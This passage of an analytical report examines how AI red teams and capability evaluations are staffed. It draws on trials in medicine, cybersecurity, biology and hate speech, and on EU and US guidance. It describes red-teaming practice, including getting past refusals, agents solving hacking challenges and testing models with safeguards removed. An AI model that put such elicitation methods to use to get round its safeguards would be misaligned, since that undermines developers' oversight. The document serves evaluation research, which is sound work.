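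The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using those models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. People with and without chatbots did about equally well at choosing a response, and most chose wrongly.

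The Oxford researchers checked whether the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in each conversation. The conversations therefore show where the knowledge was lost, which the final scores in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues could not show.

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 95% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 69% |
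| User's final answer | Under 35% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points because the right condition never came up in the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's answer. These are net figures, since some users may have named a condition that the chatbot had not mentioned.

Users caused some of the earlier loss by leaving out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

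The later loss occurred because users failed to recognise the right answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, so their choices were barely better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions. In another study, *But it sounded confident*, participants also sometimes agreed with inaccurate medical advice.

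The Oxford study did not test doctors, who would probably have described the symptoms better and recognised more of the right answers. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors with a model diagnosed patients only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Medical training may therefore narrow the gap between people using a model and the model alone, without closing it. The Oxford models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which would help when users give incomplete descriptions but not necessarily when they choose among the model's suggestions.

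The study also gives reason for caution about replacing human testers with simulated ones. Models playing patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which cases people would find difficult. Researchers already use simulated users in mental health. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes 810 adversarial conversations between chatbots and simulated vulnerable people. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of the conversations, although none of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Such tests can reveal bad answers, but the Oxford results suggest they may not show how often real users would receive them.

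*SAFE-Teen* (2026) used clinicians at an earlier stage. Twelve of them, with a median of nine years' experience, helped design a test of how chatbots respond to adolescents.

### Beginners and technical users in cybersecurity

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised cybersecurity trial with people at different skill levels. RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks, and half of them could use leading AI models from 2025.

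On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Most of these gains were not statistically significant, and the 13-point difference between the groups is even less certain. If the trial had four equal groups and about 30 per cent of each finished, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference would run from about −16 to 42 points. Experts appeared to gain more than students in OpenAI's 2024 biology trial, the opposite of the pattern here, but neither trial was large enough to establish which group gained more.

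Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most from AI on the opening questions of each attack. They suggest that AI gave people the basic skills, or the motivation, to get started. Refusals slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of them needed three or more follow-up messages.

A large hacking contest showed a similar pattern. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 per cent. Hack The Box, which organised the contest, reported that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so differences in skill or motivation could explain some of the AI teams' advantage.

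### When the two skills overlap

A study of a university contest comes unusually close to the two-by-two comparison of subject knowledge and prompting skill. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour "capture the flag" event, where people solve security puzzles to find a hidden string of text (the flag). Participants rated their own knowledge and could use an assistant built on Anthropic's models.

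| | Little AI experience | More AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Little security knowledge** | 85% solved one challenge or none | 91% solved more than one |
| **More security knowledge** | 2 of 3 people solved one challenge or none | Highest individual scores |

AI experience seems to have made up for a lack of security knowledge, much as it might have made up for a lack of biology knowledge in RAND's prompting team. But Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so the people in the top right-hand cell had practice in security as well as prompting, even if they rated their security knowledge as low. The bottom left-hand cell has only three people, so the study also provides little evidence about the effect of security knowledge on its own.

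The overlap between security expertise and skill with language models is hard to avoid. Using a model for security work involves running commands, reading error messages and deciding which output to show the model, which are all part of security work anyway. Someone who builds software around language models will have many of the same skills. Much of a virologist's training has nothing to do with computers, so it is easier to find virologists who have never used a chatbot.

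Subject knowledge still helped on the harder challenges. The person who wrote them read some of the participants' conversations and noticed that those who knew more about security gave the model theories to test and relevant details about the system, while those who knew less tended to follow the model when it took a wrong approach. One participant with no security background solved several challenges by asking the assistant to explain things, but said the main obstacle was not knowing what to ask.

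Participants with more AI experience succeeded at 62 per cent of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27 per cent for those with less. Less experienced users accounted for 91 per cent of the refusals and similar safeguard errors. Some of them repeatedly asked the model to solve a whole challenge, which worked 13 per cent of the time.

The models did better when no participant was directing them. The researchers ran 12 combinations of model and agent software, which lets a model plan and use tools by itself. The best combination would have come second in the contest, after running for about four hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers picked the best of 12 afterwards and each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge. But the agents used the same models as the participants, so most teams were getting less from those models than they could have.

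### Why a checkable answer changes who can test

Esvelt could recognise a correct answer about mirror bacteria because he already knew it. A beginner who runs a model repeatedly on a security challenge can recognise success as reliably as a professional without knowing anything about security, because a flag is either right or wrong. A patient who asks a model for ten diagnoses has no such check to help choose among them.

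An agent can use the same feedback to correct itself, so it needs much less guidance from a skilled person. In April 2026, RAND researchers gave the challenges from their trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had eight hours, and almost none solved the harder challenges.

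The researchers used simple instructions containing no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze. This is strong evidence that the tasks no longer require an expert, but no novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people may still find installing and running the agent daunting, but they expect that obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can help.

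Spending more on computing can also replace skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Letting a model process 100 million tokens of text instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and doing so took no particular technical skill.

Models have kept improving since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says the network imitates the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research.

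Experts still help decide what such a success means. RAND's challenges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need them. It takes security knowledge to build a realistic defence and to judge whether a flaw in a test system would matter in a real one. With a flag, no expert has to check whether the model succeeded, but someone still has to choose a task where success is informative.

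### Does lived experience work like expertise?

For social harms such as hate speech, the relevant knowledge may come from belonging to a group that people insult or stereotype. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make a chatbot break a rule. They received written instructions on which rule to target, how hard to push and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to focus on.

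Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the rest. Two raters then judged each conversation, and a third person weighed their arguments if they disagreed strongly. The raters usually belonged to the targeted group too, but the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison.

| Outcome | Group members | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
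| Rater said the chatbot broke either rule | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Rater said it broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Rater said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Tester made it break the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Tester made it break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

(The paper's text puts the outsiders' overall rate at 30 per cent, but its tables give 38 or 39.)

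Matching made raters more likely to report a problem, mainly with hate speech, but had no clear effect on testers' success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on breaking the targeted rule, estimated from the p-value, is about −9 to 3 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely. For breaking any rule, the interval is about −1 to 13 points, so a useful benefit is possible.

The instructions may have limited how much testers could use their knowledge. They already specified the rule and the group, so testers had less opportunity to think of a harm that outsiders would miss. Weidinger and colleagues note that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such detailed instructions. The researchers had also expected group members to write more realistic attacks, but a success rate does not measure realism.

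Instructions also strongly affected what testers looked for. In *STAR*, 645 of 3,976 sampled conversations fell into a cluster about racism, compared with 80 of 3,883 from the 2023 DEF CON contest. A developer can use instructions to direct outsiders towards a harm it already worries about, but this doesn't help with harms that nobody at the company has considered.

Group members also objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, much as a specialist notices an error that sounds reasonable to everyone else. Outsiders seemed more likely to excuse an answer because it included a disclaimer, and to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

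The comparison with expertise has limits. An experiment can show which of two virologists is right about a procedure, but there is no equivalent test when a group member and an outsider disagree about whether a remark is degrading, and how members of the group experience the remark is part of what makes it harmful. The higher reporting rate therefore does not prove that group members were more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue separately that affected people's judgements are more legitimate and should have priority. But members of a group disagree among themselves, so one rater cannot speak for all of them. All the participants lived in the United States and tested the chatbot in English, so the effect size may differ in other countries or languages.

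### Asking, noticing and verifying

The three fields require different knowledge at each stage of a test.

| Field | To ask | To notice a problem | To verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Which symptoms and circumstances matter | Which plausible answer is wrong or unsafe | Clinical knowledge, often with references |
| Cybersecurity | Little for a self-contained challenge with a current agent, more with a chatbot | Little, because the system shows whether the attack worked | None for a flag, but security expertise for a real, defended network |
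| Social harms | Which group and harm to target, which instructions can supply | How people insult or stereotype the group, including indirectly | Affected people's judgement, with no independent answer to check against |

In biology, a beginner judging a written plan for a laboratory procedure, like one judging a diagnosis, cannot easily tell a good answer from a fluent bad one. Some computational biology tasks are more like a hacking challenge, since a program can score the result and an agent can keep trying. In about eight months, cybersecurity went from chatbots that barely helped beginners to agents that needed no expert guidance. If fast, automatic feedback was a large part of the reason, a similar change should reach computational biology sooner than laboratory work, where checking an answer can take days and a failed experiment may not reveal what went wrong.

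## How should an evaluation team be staffed?

In cybersecurity, a program can often check whether a model succeeded, but a developer testing a model on biology usually needs people who can judge its answers and people who can elicit them. Few people can do both. OpenAI observed in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that most expert red teamers lack expertise in biological risk and may be unable to tell how harmful an answer is, while most biologists have little experience of exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI uses both groups and pairs them for its most sophisticated tests.

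The evidence supports this description of each group fairly well, but there is less evidence for pairing them. RAND's mixed teams did worse than its one team of skilled prompters, and in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise with Claude Mythos 5 every team was a pair, so there was no other kind of team to compare them with. No one appears to have published a comparison of such pairs with two biologists or two prompters. A pair also differs from one person with both skills, because the biologist has to notice that an answer is wrong and then explain to the prompter what to press the model on.

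### How OpenAI chooses and equips its testers

OpenAI staffs an evaluation team by first choosing which fields to test. According to Ahmad and colleagues, its own staff usually set the initial priorities because they have seen the early results. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. Misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3, so the company needed different people.

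A specialist who joins after the list of what to test has been written can add to it only if the instructions allow it. OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for unknown risks, but it may specify the field, the kind of attacker and the report format when it is checking a known risk. During testing, GPT-4o sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A list of forbidden topics probably would not have led anyone to discover this, and noticing it took no specialist training.

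The way testers reach the model also affects who can contribute. A programming interface lets them run many prompts at once but requires some technical ability, whereas anyone can use an ordinary chat window. OpenAI has built platforms that show several answers side by side, which might be especially useful to biologists who are new to language models. Most of the biologists in Esvelt's experiment seem to have accepted the first answer they got, and someone looking at five different answers is less likely to do that.

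OpenAI then has to decide which version of the model to provide. A version without safety measures can reveal early signs of a dangerous capability, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that models at this stage tend to be harder to use and less helpful, and may not show everything the finished model can do. A version with all its safeguards is closer to what an attacker would face, but its refusals can hide what it can do.

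Staffing depends largely on whether the developer gives testers a version of the model that follows instructions and never refuses. If it does, it can choose testers for their knowledge of the subject and their ability to question a model. Testing the safeguards is a separate job that needs people who are good at getting past refusals, plus a specialist or two to judge whether anything that got through matters.

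### Official guidance on expertise

The most specific official guidance is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, teams that evaluate the most advanced models must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field the risk belongs to. The chapter lists three indicative qualifications:

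- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used test for the risk
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the field and skill and experience in testing models. They must also have suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough time, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks. They must elicit capabilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about.

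The staffing requirement does not include practice at getting answers from a model. A team could meet it with a virologist and a software engineer who had both hardly used one, and that team would struggle to match a skilled attacker. RAND's prompting team had the highest score in its exercise but would not have met the requirement, since nobody on it had a background in biology. That is not a strong objection to the requirement, which covers the whole evaluation, because RAND still needed biologists to judge the plan.

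American guidance is also voluntary. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) announced a second draft of best practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, commented on staffing in both rounds of consultation. CDT (2024) wanted NIST to advise developers to include subject-matter experts in their red teams. It also wanted developers to teach red teams common ways to get past safeguards, which would give specialists some of the skill they tend to lack.

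In the second round, CDT (2025) asked for independent experts, including social scientists, to help write threat profiles and design tests as well as join red teams. Social scientists would help any team that has to estimate risk as well as severity.

UK AISI also favors involving governments because state-backed evaluators can build their national security expertise and information into their tests. Some of them may know of hazards that are not public, as Esvelt did when he tested models on mirror bacteria. They could then look for a threat that a developer's own biologists had never heard of.

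Industry experience supports the same conclusion. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft. One is that breaking an AI system does not require calculations on the model's internals, which suggests that the work often doesn't need advanced machine learning knowledge. They also conclude that judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or CBRN weapons takes a specialist. These are practitioners' opinions about what worked, and Microsoft did not compare teams with and without specialists.

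Many red teams are rather different from those described in the guidance. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with red teamers. More than half had been doing this work for less than a year, and only one was a subject specialist, in risk and crisis management. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar problem, that many red teamers have no training outside their technical field, and recommends teams with a wider mix of skills.

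Outsiders often can't tell what expertise a developer used. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company that calls its expert red teamers "critical in surfacing early insights", but gives it 10 per cent for open-ended testing by third parties and asks it to describe the experts' backgrounds and methods. Even with that description, outsiders would usually lack a comparison with what people could do using ordinary tools, which red-team reports rarely include, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026).

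### Putting a specialist's knowledge into a test

According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the 322 multiple-choice questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. Many questions came from practical problems in the virologists' own experiments, and the designers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. For comparison, experts answered questions in their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed.

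A developer can now put all 322 questions to every version of a model without a virologist's help. Suppose each question took four hours to write and check, or about 1,290 hours in total. The ten biologists who planned attacks with Claude Mythos Preview had up to 16 hours each, or up to 160 hours for one model. If every model took that long, the written test would use less specialist time once a developer had tested more than eight models or versions.

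The comparison with experts may stop being useful before then. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 95 per cent of the virologists. Once a model has beaten nearly all the experts, a higher score still shows improvement, but the experts' scores no longer help a developer decide how worried to be.

OpenAI used specialists' knowledge differently when it tested GPT-6.2. The system card, which Turner quotes, describes a test called Bio-Probe. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public, from experiments they had carried out in 2025 or 2026. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis.

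The model can't have memorised these answers, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion. But 21 results is a very small sample. If a model's predictions are right 70 per cent of the time, its score on 21 independent cases has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 21), or 10 percentage points. It could easily score anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, and 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin. Scoring the probabilities instead of counting right answers would make the test more sensitive, though the sample would still be small. The test may also not work for later models, because academics usually publish their results and those models may train on them.

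| | Live conversation | Written questions | Unpublished results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' time | Hours for every model | Mostly a one-off cost | Little, if the experiments are already done |
| Can it pursue a wrong or evasive answer? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it reveal a hazard nobody had listed? | Yes | Hardly ever | Hardly ever |
| Source of the right answer | The specialist's judgement at the time | Specialists' judgement in advance | The experiment |
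| What makes it less useful | Models that know more than the specialist | Leaked questions, or models far ahead of the experts | Publication |

The most serious loss with a written test is probably that the tester can't follow up. A test that recorded only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answer about mirror bacteria might well have missed what Esvelt got from it by following up. But because every model gets the same written questions, a change in the score is more likely to reflect a change in the model than in the tester's mood or skill.

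Developers can combine the two approaches by having specialists write a small set of prompts and a model produce variations on them. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on those from red teamers, then used an automated classifier to check how the system handled them. Ren and colleagues found that automated tools depended on subject experts for their starting material. Model-written variations make a test larger, but they don't necessarily cover new ideas.

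Specialists also risk becoming mere suppliers of data. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations often gave subject experts this role and little say in how a system was designed. A developer that used its biologists only to write prompts would waste their knowledge of which threats matter.

### How much the instructions matter

The person who writes a red team's instructions may influence its findings as much as some of the testers do. In a November 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways in which the instructions differed. They then rewrote five sets of instructions for human red teamers into 45 versions that varied in which harms they named and how narrowly they described them.

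One language model used each version to attack five target models. This gave 22,500 simulated attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

Overall, about 17 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A typical change in the type of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change in the target model by about 1.31. Starting from 17 per cent, the first change would raise the success rate to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21 per cent. The type of harm named in the instructions therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model.

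Instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14.4 per cent for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent for those that did not. These differences are less certain, because whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, and something else about those originals could have caused the differences.

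Because no people took part in the attacks, the study doesn't measure expertise. A specialist might ignore poor instructions, or might follow them more faithfully than a machine would. The success rate measures how often a model complied, so accurate and useless answers could both count as successes.

Anyone comparing specialists with other testers should give both groups the same instructions, since a difference in wording could produce a gap that looks like an effect of expertise. It may also be worth having a specialist write the instructions. A virologist who helps decide what a team of twenty testers looks for could affect all of the team's conversations, rather than the one-twentieth they would conduct as a tester. Nobody seems to have tested this with human teams.

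A red team that finds few risks may have had the wrong instructions or the wrong members. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a team's instructions and membership among the factors that can change its results, and warns that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

### What agents leave for people to do

Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish between chatbots, which could help beginners by making knowledge easier to get, and specialised biological AI models, which could help experts do more. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents are changing this, because an agent could modify or build a specialised biological model for someone who doesn't know how.

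Early tests suggest this is at least partly possible. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could manage initial interactions with specialised biological software. The researchers think this could lower the expertise an attacker needs, and they recommend testing whether agents can also use such tools for design. Producing a working design is much harder than getting the software to run.

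SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with people who had a doctorate in biology, at least a year of molecular biology experience and two years of coding experience. The agents consistently matched or beat them on well-documented technical procedures, but had more mixed results on tasks requiring biological creativity. Few people have this combination of skills. A developer no longer needs them to operate the software during a test like this, but SecureBio needed them to establish what a good human score was.

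Agents can also work for a long time without guidance. Turner's extracts from the GPT-6.2 system card include an exercise in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model designed the experiment, operated the instruments and had to recover from its own mistakes. Nobody steered it after the start, so a tester's skill in conversation could make no difference at that stage. But people still had to choose suitable organisms and build a realistic simulation, and OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold above which a result would be worrying.

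People's work has shifted in a similar way in ordinary scientific programming. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* describes agents that have considerable scientific knowledge and can work through complex code towards well-defined goals. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, which covers the same project, reports that much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. Someone still had to define the goal and judge whether the science was right.

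Automation can increase the demand for that kind of checking. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated testing of GPT-5.6, along with expert and outside testers. Feffer and colleagues had too many results to review by hand. A specialist who spent two minutes on each of 22,500 answers would need 750 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks.

Automated graders can reduce the number of answers that specialists have to read, though they tend to misjudge severity. Suppose a grader flags the 2 per cent of answers it rates worst. A specialist could review those 450 in 15 hours, then spend another 10 hours on a random 300 of the 22,050 unflagged answers. If none of the 300 was serious, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the unflagged answers were, but that could still mean some 220 serious answers that nobody had read. A small team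 of specialists can therefore supervise a very large automated test, but can't guarantee that the test missed nothing.

### Scarce specialists and dangerous knowledge

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that external red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to do it on a large scale. For some hazards, there are also few experts to hire. AI Frontiers puts the number of virologists from top programmes at a few hundred, and many of them presumably don't want to test chatbots.

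The EU chapter allows for this shortage. A developer that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty. The exemption is realistic, but it is most likely to apply to the most specialised risks, where an outside opinion would be especially valuable. Technical staff are hard to find too. The chairs who led the drafting described the market for top talent willing to work in government as "extremely tight", and wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

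An outside organisation can spread the cost of specialists by employing them to test models from several developers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such an arrangement. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the assessment, and SecureBio combined standard tests with manual assessment by biologists. Specialists who do this repeatedly should also get better at questioning models, a skill few testers combine with subject expertise.

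Hiring more specialists makes a team more likely to find an unusual hazard, but also more likely to leak information about it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can produce information that would help an attacker, such as a new way past a model's safeguards. If each tester had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2 per cent with two testers and about 40 per cent with fifty.

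OpenAI kept the testing group very small when it asked two pandemic experts to look for new threats with GPT-6.2 Astra. They worked in a secure environment, shared no details outside the group, and published only a general verdict. These restrictions seem justified for the most sensitive hazards, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether two other experts would have elicited more from the model. Outside evaluators under the EU chapter must also have suitable security measures and agree to protect confidential business information.

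Early access can also give specialists an unfair advantage in their own research or business, and the work can expose them to disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

A developer with only a few specialists should probably use them first to choose the threats, help write the instructions and check the worst answers, because mistakes in these tasks can undermine the whole test. If time remains, the specialists could question a model without safeguards alongside skilled prompters, concentrating on hazards where no program can check the answer. Getting past refusals needs much less of their time. Larger developers can have specialists do more of the questioning, and could randomly assign some of them to work with either a prompter or another specialist. This would require little more than an ordinary red-team exercise, and would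 start to show whether pairing specialists with prompters is worthwhile.
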